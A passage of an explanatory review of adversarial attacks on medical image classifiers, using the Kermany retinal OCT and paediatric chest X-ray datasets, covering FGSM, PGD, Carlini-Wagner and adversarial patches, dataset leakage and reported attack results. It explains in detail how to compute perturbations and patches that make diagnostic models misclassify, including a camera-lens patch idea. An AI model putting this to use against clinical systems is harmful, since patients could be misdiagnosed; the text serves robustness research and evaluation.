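# Adversarial attacks and defences in medical image classifiers, with the Kermany chest X-ray and retinal OCT images as a test case

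## How a small change to an image misleads a classifier

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The altered image looks the same as the original to a person. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently showed how to compute such inputs efficiently for neural networks. Classifiers for X-rays and retinal scans are the same kind of network, and the same methods work on them.

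### What a clinical image classifier takes in and puts out

A grey-scale image is a grid of numbers. Each pixel usually holds one of 256 grey levels, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and researchers often rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so that a step of one grey level is 1/255. The classifier takes in the grid as one long list x. It computes a score for each possible diagnosis, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and reports the most probable class. With two classes, say pneumonia and normal, a single score s is enough, and the probability of pneumonia is 1/(1 + e^−s). A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of −2 gives 12%, and a score of 1.5 gives 82%.

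In a chest X-ray, bone and dense tissue appear white and air-filled lung appears dark. A local white patch in the lung can be a sign of pneumonia, as Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) note in *Transfusion*. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to image the retina in cross-section, as a stack of lighter and darker layers. The person reading the scan looks for places where fluid or deposits have pushed the layers out of shape. In 2018, Kermany and colleagues published a large set of both kinds of image, which researchers have since used in many attack experiments. A fundus photograph, another common picture of the retina, shows the back of the eye face-on and in colour.

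Medical datasets typically contain several thousand to a couple of hundred thousand images, according to Raghu and colleagues, compared with roughly a million in ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Developers therefore usually take a network already trained on ImageNet, replace the final layer with one for the few diagnoses they need, and continue training on the clinical images. This is called transfer learning. The review *Transfer learning for medical image classification* distinguishes two approaches. Developers either freeze the earlier layers, which pick out visual patterns, and train only the new final stage, or they also train the earlier layers on the clinical images, which is called fine-tuning. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, for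 all three of their clinical tasks.

The benefit of pretraining on everyday photographs is less clear than its popularity suggests. Raghu and colleagues found that it improved diagnostic performance little when networks were then trained on about 200,000 clinical images, and more when they were trained on 5,000, mainly for large networks. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) raises the same doubt about grey-scale images in particular, because what a network learns from colour photographs matches them poorly. The practice is convenient for attackers whether or not it improves diagnosis, because many clinical classifiers start from the same few public networks.

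### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training needs a loss function, L(θ, x, y), which measures how far the output of a network with weights θ is from the correct answer y on image x. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If that probability is 88%, the loss is 0.13; if it is 18%, the loss is 1.7. The training program computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

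An attacker uses the same machinery in reverse. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker changes the image so as to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard formulation, which for a limit on size reads:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, the pattern of pixel changes that the attacker adds, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The sum x + δ must also be a valid image, with every pixel between black and white. An image x + δ that the classifier gets wrong is an adversarial example.

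The budget rests on the assumption, stated in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), that a change this small does not alter the image's true class. Without a limit, an attacker could paint a white patch into a healthy lung, and a classifier that then reported pneumonia would be correct about the altered image.

The size of δ depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so a budget of ε = 2/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to two grey levels. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 budget permits a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, use L∞, the most common choice, which they say agrees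 with human perception. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, hold that no norm perfectly measures what people notice.

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, test L∞ budgets from 2/255, which they class as near-imperceptible, to 32/255, which they class as clearly visible. Budgets from different papers can be compared only if they use the same pixel scale. For example, a budget of 0.007 is nearly two grey levels on a scale from 0 to 1, but only one level on the scale used by GoogLeNet.

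A nontargeted (or "untargeted") attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the class the attacker chose. In a targeted attack, the attacker therefore lowers the loss for the chosen class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. With two classes, there is no difference between the attacks because only one wrong answer exists. With several diagnoses, a targeted attack is harder, but an attacker who wants a particular false diagnosis needs one.

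### Computing the perturbation

The simplest method takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, moving every pixel up or down by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

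One step is a crude way to climb if the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π brings any pixel that has moved outside the budget back within it. Suppose a pixel starts at grey level 100 with a budget of two levels. If the steps move it to 103, the projection returns it to 102. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, unlike the otherwise similar basic iterative method (BIM).

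Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images from small standard datasets of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. From this, the team conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The conjecture is based on experiments and has not been proved, but it explains why PGD became the default test.

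Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the classifier assign image x to a target class, instead of the highest loss within a fixed size limit. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f is zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives the target class, and it searches for the constant c that best balances the two terms.

These three methods are still the usual benchmarks. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) compares its own attack with all of them, and argues that changes bounded pixel by pixel may not look like any variation that occurs in real radiographs. Carlini and colleagues concede the point about realism, but defend tests limited to small changes because a classifier that fails them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, though one that passes may still fail against those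 attackers.

### A worked example

The simplest classifier is a linear one. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, and converts the score into a probability of disease. In this example, the image has one grey channel of 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of the widely used Inception v3 network, for a total of 89,401 pixels. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a healthy patient's image has a score of −2, which corresponds to a 12% probability of disease.

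The attacker now changes each pixel by a single grey level, 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Pixels with a positive weight go up and pixels with a negative weight go down. Each change adds 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.00004, to the score. But all 89,401 changes push the same way, and together they add

89,401 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 3.5

The score rises from −2 to 1.5 and the probability of disease from 12% to 82%.

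Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel, and what remains typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels. That square root is 299 here, so the score moves by about 299 × 0.00004, or 0.01, and the probability by about a tenth of a percentage point. The noise and the attack have the same L∞ and L2 sizes and differ only in direction, but the attack moves the score about 300 times as far.

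Goodfellow and colleagues derived that, with n pixels and weights of average size m, changing each pixel by at most ε can shift the score by ε·m·n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels even when the limit on each pixel stays the same, provided that the weights do not shrink as the image gets larger. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. In their demonstration, a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on the perturbed ones. The perturbation used a much larger budget of 0.25, which people can see but which leaves the digits readable.

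Real networks are not linear, because they apply simple non-linear functions between their many layers of weighted sums. The best direction for the attacker therefore differs from image to image and can change as the image is altered. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are still close enough to linear for the same explanation to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this argument and rejected it, because the original image and its FGSM version lay in different linear pieces of the network's function and the path between them crossed more bends than a path in a random direction. Carlini and Wagner, however, measured the target class's score along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found that it rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can be true, since the score can rise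 at a fairly steady rate along a path with many small bends.

So the linear account is doubtful as a full theory of why adversarial examples exist. But they can still work through many tiny changes that add up because they all push the output one way, and this is not limited to toy models. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 misclassify everyday photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

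### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD use the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's weights. An attack computed with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. Few real attackers would have such knowledge, but according to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

A black-box attack does not require access to the model's internals. If the attacker can submit images and see the output probabilities, they can estimate the gradient's direction by testing small changes. If the system returns only a diagnosis, the attacker can still find the boundary between two classes by trial and error. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also avoid queries entirely by training a substitute model, computing a white-box attack on it, and relying on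 transfer, meaning the attack's success on a model other than the one it was computed for. (This is different from transfer learning, although models derived from the same pretrained model may share weaknesses.) In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker must construct the attack after the defender has completely specified the defence. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. A researcher may have every weight of a defended model and still run PGD with its default settings. A defence that merely garbles the gradient will then appear to work, even though an attacker using a different method could still find the adversarial examples. In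 *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose evaluations had already attempted adaptive attacks.

### How researchers measure success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the same share under a particular attack, and the figure means little unless the attack, its norm and its budget are reported with it. The figure is an upper limit because a stronger attack can lower it, so the failure of a weak attack does not show that the classifier is robust.

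The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. Researchers use it mainly for universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that mislead a classifier on most images. It does not depend on the correct labels, so it can differ from the drop in accuracy. Suppose a classifier with several classes gets 90 of 100 images right, but only 30 of those 90 under attack. The attack also moves 4 of the 10 images it originally got wrong to a different wrong class. Robust accuracy is then 30% and the fooling rate is 64%. "Attack success rate", another common measure, is 70% if researchers count every image that ends up misclassified, as Curl and colleagues do, and 67% if they calculate it only over the 90 images that were right before the attack.

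The targeted success rate measures a targeted attack by the share of images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. If the count includes all test images, and the classifier already assigned 40% of them to that class before the attack, a perturbation with no effect still scores 40%.

Unlike accuracy, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold at which a probability becomes a diagnosis. The ROC curve plots the share of diseased images that a classifier flags against the share of healthy images that it flags by mistake, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the diseased image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so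 the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An attack can push the AUC well below 0.5 by making healthy images score higher than diseased ones. Researchers also use the AUC to grade detectors, which are programs that try to tell altered images from unaltered ones, and a high AUC then means that the attack is easier to detect.

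## The Kermany OCT and chest X-ray images as a benchmark

In February 2018, Daniel Kermany, Kang Zhang and colleagues published "Identifying Medical Diagnoses and Treatable Diseases by Image-Based Deep Learning" in the journal *Cell* and released the images they used. They aimed to screen patients for common retinal diseases that cause blindness, as Medical Xpress reported in *Artificial intelligence quickly and accurately diagnoses eye diseases and pneumonia* (2018). Existing methods needed millions of training images, and the team wanted to use far fewer.

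They did so by transfer learning, taking Inception v3, already trained on ImageNet, freezing its earlier layers and training only a new final stage on OCT scans. According to Shaw's *AI, Transfer Learning, and Retinal Disease*, they used 108,312 scans from 4,686 patients for training and 1,000 scans from 633 patients for testing. Accuracy was 96.6%, sensitivity (the share of diseased cases classified as diseased) was 97.8%, and specificity (the share of healthy cases classified as healthy) was 97.4%. On a separate set of scans, the classifier's referral decisions were comparable to those of six experienced ophthalmologists.

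The team also ran occlusion tests, covering one part of a scan at a time and recording how much the classifier's output changed. According to Shaw, these tests confirmed that the classifier relied on the features that distinguish the diseases.

The chest X-rays served to show that the same method worked on another kind of image. Medical Xpress reports that the method distinguished viral from bacterial pneumonia in children with more than 90% accuracy. Doctors treat bacterial pneumonia with antibiotics immediately, but for viral pneumonia they mostly treat the symptoms.

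Human graders labelled the images. For the OCT scans, trained students removed the poor images, four ophthalmologists independently graded the rest, and two senior retinal specialists checked the results. According to *UMLF-COVID*, a later study that reused the X-rays, those images were screened for quality, then two physicians graded each one and another expert checked for grading errors.

### The classes

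The OCT scans fall into four classes, and three of them are diseases of the macula, the small central area of the retina that gives sharp vision. Liew and Agaian (2025), in *Comprehensive Survey of OCT-Based Disorders Diagnosis*, describe each disease:

- Choroidal neovascularisation (CNV) is the growth of abnormal blood vessels under the retina. The vessels leak blood and fluid and can damage central vision quickly. The condition is also known as wet age-related macular degeneration. The latest version of the dataset has 37,455 scans of it.
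- Diabetic macular oedema (DME) is a swelling of the macula. High blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina, and the fluid that leaks from them collects there. There are 11,598 scans.
- Drusen are small deposits that build up as the macula ages, and are an early sign of macular degeneration. There are 8,866 scans.
- The remaining 51,390 scans are normal.

Kermany and colleagues treated CNV and DME as urgent referrals, drusen as a routine referral, and a normal scan as a case for observation. Some errors that an attacker can cause therefore have much worse consequences than others, but the fooling rate counts each as one changed prediction. For example, a patient with CNV loses an urgent referral if the scan is classified as normal, but still sees a specialist soon if it is classified as DME.

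The X-rays comprise 1,583 normal images and 4,273 of pneumonia. Of the pneumonia images, 2,780 are bacterial and 1,493 viral, according to *Analyzing inter-reader variability affecting deep ensemble learning for COVID-19 detection*. Many later users merge these into a single pneumonia class, which removes the distinction doctors use to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics.

Both collections are unbalanced. Labelling every X-ray "pneumonia" would be right 73% of the time, and labelling every OCT scan "normal" would be right 47% of the time. On the OCT test sets, which contain equal numbers of each class, the second figure falls to 25%. Imbalance also distorts the fooling rate. If a classifier labels every X-ray in the collection correctly, and a universal perturbation then makes it label them all "pneumonia", the fooling rate is only 27%, because only the predictions for normal images change.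 A perturbation that made it label them all "normal" would have a fooling rate of 73%, although both perturbations control the output completely.

### Versions, copies and splits

The images are on Mendeley Data, a public repository, in three versions. Version 2, *Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images for Classification* (Kermany, 2018), dates from 6 January 2018, before the *Cell* paper appeared. Version 3, *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images* (Kermany, 2018), followed on 1 June, with a request that users download the most recent version "to maintain accuracy". According to both descriptions, the training and test sets contain independent patients, but this is not true of version 2.

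Versions 2 and 3 have the same numbers of CNV, DME and drusen scans, but version 2 has 26,565 normal scans, about half as many as version 3. Their test sets also differ. Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets and running competitions, hosts a popular copy of the OCT scans that follows version 2, as well as a copy of the X-rays.

MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images in a uniform format, includes another pair of copies, OCTMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *MedMNIST v2*, made them from the Kermany images by cropping each one to a central square and shrinking it to 28 × 28 pixels. They kept the original test sets and split the original training sets 9:1 into training images and validation images, which developers use to tune a model before the final test.

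| Copy | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCT, Mendeley version 2 and Kaggle | 83,484 | 32 | 968 |
| OCT, Mendeley version 3 | 108,312 | none | 1,000 |
| OCTMNIST | 97,477 | 10,832 | 1,000 |
| Chest X-rays, Mendeley version 3 | 5,232 | none | 624 |
| Chest X-rays, Kaggle | 5,216 | 16 | 624 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 4,708 | 524 | 624 |

The published figure for version 3 is three scans higher than the count in OCTMNIST, a difference too small to matter. The tiny validation sets are a bigger problem. With only 16 X-rays, a single changed prediction can move validation accuracy by about six percentage points, which is too coarse for choosing between two models or two defences. A researcher who notices this may tune on the test set instead, which makes the test result too optimistic.

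### Scans of one patient in both training and test sets

An OCT machine records a volume of tissue as a stack of cross-sections, and neighbouring ones show almost the same anatomy with similar noise. The version 3 training set has about 23 scans per patient, so splitting such a collection image by image puts near-copies of many training scans in the test set. This is a form of data leakage, an overlap between training and test data that inflates the test result. The classifier can score well by recognising patients from the training set, without having learned what the disease looks like.

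Each file name in the Kermany data contains a randomised patient number. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) compared these numbers between the training and test sets. In version 2, 92% of the test images came from patients who also appeared in the training set, compared with none in version 3. They also found test images in version 2 that looked much like training images of the same patient.

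They then trained the same small network, LightOCT, on data divided in two ways. One assigned individual scans to the test set at random, and the other kept each patient's scans either all in the test set or all out of it. Each test set had 1,000 scans per class, and they trained 50 models for each method, in ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation. They also trained one model on each of the splits that Kermany supplied. Besides accuracy, they reported the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. It is more reliable than accuracy when classes are unbalanced.

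| Data and split | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2, as supplied | 91.1% | 0.886 |
| Version 2, divided by image | 77.0% | 0.707 |
| Version 2, divided by patient | 66.9% | 0.588 |
| Version 3, as supplied | 70.4% | 0.644 |
| Version 3, divided by image | 73.8% | 0.673 |
| Version 3, divided by patient | 67.1% | 0.600 |

On version 2, accuracy was 24 percentage points higher with the supplied split than with a split by patient, and 10 points higher with a random split by image. Tampu and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap in the images themselves, in addition to the shared patients. On version 3, where the supplied split has no shared patients, accuracy was still 3 points higher than with the split by patient.

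The effect can be larger on smaller collections. On another retinal dataset, with 45 patients, LightOCT's accuracy fell from 90% to 60% when Tampu and colleagues divided the scans by patient. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* cites a similar case in brain imaging, where accuracy fell from 94% to 66%. A second brain study, *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, measured the two kinds of overlap separately. Removing leakage lowered accuracy by 3.9 to 9.6 points on test images that originally had a copy in the training data, and by 2.3 to 6.9 points on those that originally shared only a patient with it. Accuracy on images with neither link hardly changed on average.

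Despite these results, some high accuracies on the Kermany scans may be real. LightOCT has only two convolutional layers, and Tampu and colleagues trained it from scratch without tuning the settings for each dataset. Larger networks have reached 96% to 99% on version 3 as supplied, where no patient numbers overlap. The *Cell* paper's 96.6% comes from a test set of the same size and make-up. Tampu and colleagues could not reproduce such figures on version 3, even with the architecture and training method of one of the studies that reported them, and they question whether the published accuracies are real. Their experiments show how much leakage helped LightOCT, but not how much it helped a pretrained network many times the size.

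Oliveira, David and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Assessment in Medical Imaging Analysis*, come closer to an answer for such networks. They worked with the 968-image test set and also noticed the shared patients. They removed all scans of the test patients from the training and validation data, which left out about a third of the images, and kept any patient from appearing in both training and validation. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 then scored 89.95% on the validation set and 98.04% on the test set. Both figures are averages over the four classes, so the difference in class mix between the two sets does not explain the gap.

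Neither set shared patients with the training data, so the supplied test images seem to be easier than scans of randomly chosen new patients. The supplied split's 3-point advantage in version 3 also suggests this, though it comes from a single trained model. An accuracy of 98% on these images may therefore overstate how well the classifier would do on new patients, even if there is no leakage.

Oliveira and colleagues also made heat maps of the regions that influenced each decision. For three of the classes, the network used plausible parts of the retina. But in two poor-quality drusen scans, it relied on the blank borders that appear when the operator positions the scan badly. This makes the occlusion tests in the *Cell* paper less reassuring, at least for ResNet-50 and drusen.

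Tampu and colleagues list two studies that trained on version 2 and tested on version 3, with accuracies of 99.6% and 99.8%. The versions contain the same number of scans of each disease, so they probably draw on the same pool, and patients in the version 3 test set may well be in the version 2 training set. The clean split in version 3 prevents this overlap only if the model is also trained on version 3.

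OCTMNIST uses the version 3 test set, so its test patients are separate from its training patients. Its validation patients may not be. Yang and colleagues specify a split by patient for datasets that had no official split, but for the OCT scans they give only the ratio of training to validation images, nine to one. If they split those scans by image, validation accuracy will be too high, and anyone who uses it to decide when to stop training will stop too late.

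### What leakage may do to robust accuracy

Tampu and colleagues ran no attacks, so the effect of leakage on robust accuracy can only be inferred, and it should depend on the classifier. If a white-box attack is strong enough to make an undefended network wrong on every image, robust accuracy is zero on any split, and leakage changes only the accuracy before the attack. On version 2, LightOCT would fall to zero from 91% with the supplied split and from 67% with a split by patient. A paper that measures the attack's damage by the drop in accuracy would therefore report much more damage with the supplied split, for the same attack on the same kind of network.

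Leakage is more misleading when researchers test a defence. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify both training images and slightly altered versions of them correctly. A test scan taken next to a training scan in the same eye can benefit from that training in a way that a new patient's scan can't. If a defended classifier had a robust accuracy of 60% on patients it had seen and 40% on patients it hadn't, the 92% overlap in version 2 would produce a test result of about 58%, while a hospital should expect 40% on new patients.

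A detector trained to recognise altered scans, or a universal perturbation computed on the training images, can also look more general than it is if the test scans are near-copies of the training scans. Leakage can also favour one model over another. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, removing the leakage lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 to 7.8 points, depending on the classifier, so a ranking of defences on version 2 might change under a proper split.

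### X-rays of young children from one centre

All the chest X-rays come from children aged one to five at a single medical centre in Guangzhou, so clean or robust accuracy measured on them applies primarily to that group. *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* lists ways that age alters a chest image. The lungs keep maturing until about 20 in women and 25 in men, and in old age thinner chest muscles make the lungs look more transparent. Most other public collections consist mainly of adults, including four of the five large chest X-ray datasets in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*.

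A classifier can't use age to tell two classes apart if both contain only young children. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, developers needed X-rays of people without COVID-19 and took them from existing collections. In *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021) examined 201 peer-reviewed papers and found that 60% used images from before the pandemic. The Kermany X-rays were the most common choice. Developers usually combined them with COVID-19 images of adults from outside China, so a classifier could separate the groups by age or by anything else that differed between the hospitals.

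*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes how one team discovered this in its own classifier. Maps of the regions that influenced its decisions highlighted the shoulders, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. The team's medical experts recognised the growth plates of children's upper arm bones, which close as the skeleton matures. The images came from a prize-winning Kaggle dataset that had merged several earlier ones. The team traced them and found that the "normal" and "viral pneumonia" classes consisted entirely of children from the Kermany dataset, while most of the COVID-19 patients were older adults.

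Roberts and colleagues made the same criticism in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), which reviewed 62 COVID-19 papers and found none fit for clinical use. In a University of Cambridge statement quoted by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, Roberts said that models trained on such mixtures could usefully do no more than distinguish children from adults. Merged datasets also bring back leakage because, as Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues point out, the same case can enter a merged collection by two routes and end up in both the training and test sets.

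The robust accuracy of such a COVID-19 classifier therefore has no clear medical meaning. A perturbation that changes the prediction from "normal" to "COVID-19" may work by disguising the signs of a child's skeleton. The ease of doing so is little evidence of how easily an attacker could hide or imitate the disease.

Roberts and colleagues also warn that a research community can overfit to a public dataset if everyone uses it without adding new data. The warning also applies to the OCT scans, which people had downloaded from Kaggle more than 14,500 times by February 2022. Each time a team keeps a method because it scores well on the same 968 or 1,000 test images, scores on those images predict performance on new patients slightly less well, even if no patient is in both the training and test sets.

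### Why results at 28 × 28 pixels do not carry over

MedMNIST is popular because its images are small enough for quick experiments on an ordinary computer. Yang and colleagues designed it to compare learning methods, and say it focuses on machine learning and leaves out the rest of a clinical system. Robustness measured on MedMNIST doesn't apply to full-size images because of three differences.

The first is the number of pixels. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, changing each of 89,401 pixels by one grey level moved the score by 3.5. With weights of the same size, the same change to the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image would move it by only 0.03. In practice the smaller image would have larger weights, because the same evidence is spread over fewer pixels. If the typical weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pixels, as it is in the usual methods for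 initialising a network, the attacker's effect on the score grows with that square root, which for a square image is the length of its side. The effect is then about 11 times as large at 299 × 299 as at 28 × 28, so a budget of 8/255 on the small image would have the effect of less than one grey level per pixel on the larger one.

This calculation suggests that tests on small images make classifiers look more robust than they would be at full size. It is exact only for a linear classifier, and a deep network may depart from it in either direction, so robust accuracy has to be measured at each size.

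The second difference is how much detail the images retain. The widest OCT scans measure 1,536 × 496 pixels. Cropping one to a central square removes two thirds of its width, and shrinking it then averages more than 300 original pixels into each remaining one, which can erase small drusen. A classifier for OCTMNIST must rely on coarse shapes and shades, so attacking it provides little evidence about the fine detail that a full-size classifier may use and an attacker may exploit.

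Resizing an image also alters the perturbation. If an attacker computes a fine pattern on the original scan, shrinking the scan averages most of it away. If the attacker computes the pattern at 28 × 28 and enlarges it, it turns into blocks or smooth blotches, which a clinician may notice even at a value of ε where a fine-grained pattern would be invisible.

Researchers can now avoid these limits by using larger images. *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* (2025) lists versions of the two-dimensional MedMNIST datasets at 64, 128 and 224 pixels a side. The largest matches the usual input size of many ImageNet networks but is still far below the roughly 2,000 × 2,000 pixels of many of the original X-rays.

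### Which attack studies used these images

Readers can easily confuse the Kermany X-rays with ChestX-ray14, a US National Institutes of Health collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, most of them adults. A program extracted its 14 disease labels from written reports. Two of the best-known studies of attacks on medical classifiers, by Finlayson and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, used ChestX-ray14 and no Kermany images. Studies of universal perturbations by Hirano and colleagues and by Minagi and colleagues used Kermany's OCT scans and X-rays.

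| Study | Kermany OCT | Kermany X-rays | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | no | no | ChestX-ray14, fundus photographs, skin lesions |
| Ma and colleagues | no | no | ChestX-ray14, fundus photographs, skin lesions |
| Hirano and colleagues | yes | yes | skin lesions |
| Minagi and colleagues | yes | yes | skin lesions |

The chest X-ray results of the first two studies can therefore differ from those of the last two because of the patients, the labels or the diagnosis, as well as the attack.

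The images remain in use. *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* includes OCTMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST among its datasets. Liew and Agaian, whose 2025 survey also covers adversarial attacks on OCT classifiers, call the OCT scans the "UCSD Dataset" and note that some papers use a trimmed-down version, whose class counts match those of version 2. Where a paper does not name its version, a test set of 968 scans usually indicates version 2, with its shared patients, and a test set of 1,000 usually indicates version 3 or OCTMNIST.

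## Attacks computed for a single image

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues built three clinical classifiers and attacked them with methods developed on everyday photographs. The first looked in fundus photographs for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) serious enough for referral. The second looked in ChestX-ray14 images for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse). The third separated melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs of the skin. All three were fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks modelled on prominent published systems.

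The team ran PGD with 20 steps and a budget of ε = 0.02 but did not state the pixel scale. This budget is about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about two and a half if they run from −1 to 1, which is also common. The team describes the changes as imperceptible but reports no test with clinicians.

The black-box version used an independently trained substitute model with the same architecture. The table shows the accuracy for each attack, with the AUC in brackets, and includes patches, which are a different kind of attack.

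| Images | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, white-box | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| PGD, through a substitute | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
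| Adversarial patch, through a substitute | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.4% (0.000) |

When the attacker had full access to the model, projected gradient descent (PGD) made it misclassify every test image, with an average confidence of 100%. In the transfer attacks, confidence averaged 91% to 93%, close to the 90% to 96% on unaltered images, so a hospital could not have caught these errors by looking for low-confidence predictions.

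Under the transferred attack, the skin classifier usually scored harmless moles higher than melanomas (AUC 0.071), and moving the threshold would not have corrected this. Even so, its accuracy of 37.9% seems to have been the highest of the classifiers.

### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small picture, like a sticker, that covers part of the image. The attacker can change the pixels under it by any amount but leaves the rest of the image alone. Finlayson and colleagues followed a method that Brown and colleagues had published in 2017, which looks for the patch p that maximises

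E[log P(target class | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here A pastes the patch onto image x at location l, after a rotation and scaling t. E is the average over many images, locations and transformations. At each step, the program pastes the current patch onto training images at random positions, computes how each pixel of the patch affects the probability of the target class, and adjusts the pixels to raise that probability.

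Because of this averaging, the finished patch works at any angle and on images that weren't used to compute it. The attacker can therefore compute it once and reuse it, unlike a PGD perturbation. But reducing accuracy to near 0% requires two patches, one that makes the classifier label healthy images as diseased and one that does the reverse.

The patch's scale was 0.4. If this is the ratio of the patch's width to the image's, a square patch covers 16% of the image, and anyone who looks at the image will see it. Such an attack makes sense only where a program reads the image and nobody checks it. Its advantage is that the attacker may not need to alter the image file. Finlayson and colleagues, who tested their patch digitally, suggest that someone could fix a patch to the camera lens so that the image contains it when first recorded.

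As a control, they made patches from the real images to which the model gave the highest probability of the target class. These patches had the same scale and random rotations but did much less damage. A real image contains only as much evidence of a disease as the disease produces, and shrinking and rotating the image probably removes some of that evidence. The pixels of an adversarial patch can take whatever values raise the score most, even if no lesion could look like that.

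The control patches also reduced performance. On chest X-rays, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, but the AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, little better than guessing. Accuracy can hide this kind of failure when the classes are unbalanced. Some of the damage done by an adversarial patch may therefore come from pasting a foreign picture over the scan. But the adversarial patches did much more damage than the controls, almost completely reversing the ranking of diseased and healthy images.

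### Ten attacks on chest X-ray classifiers

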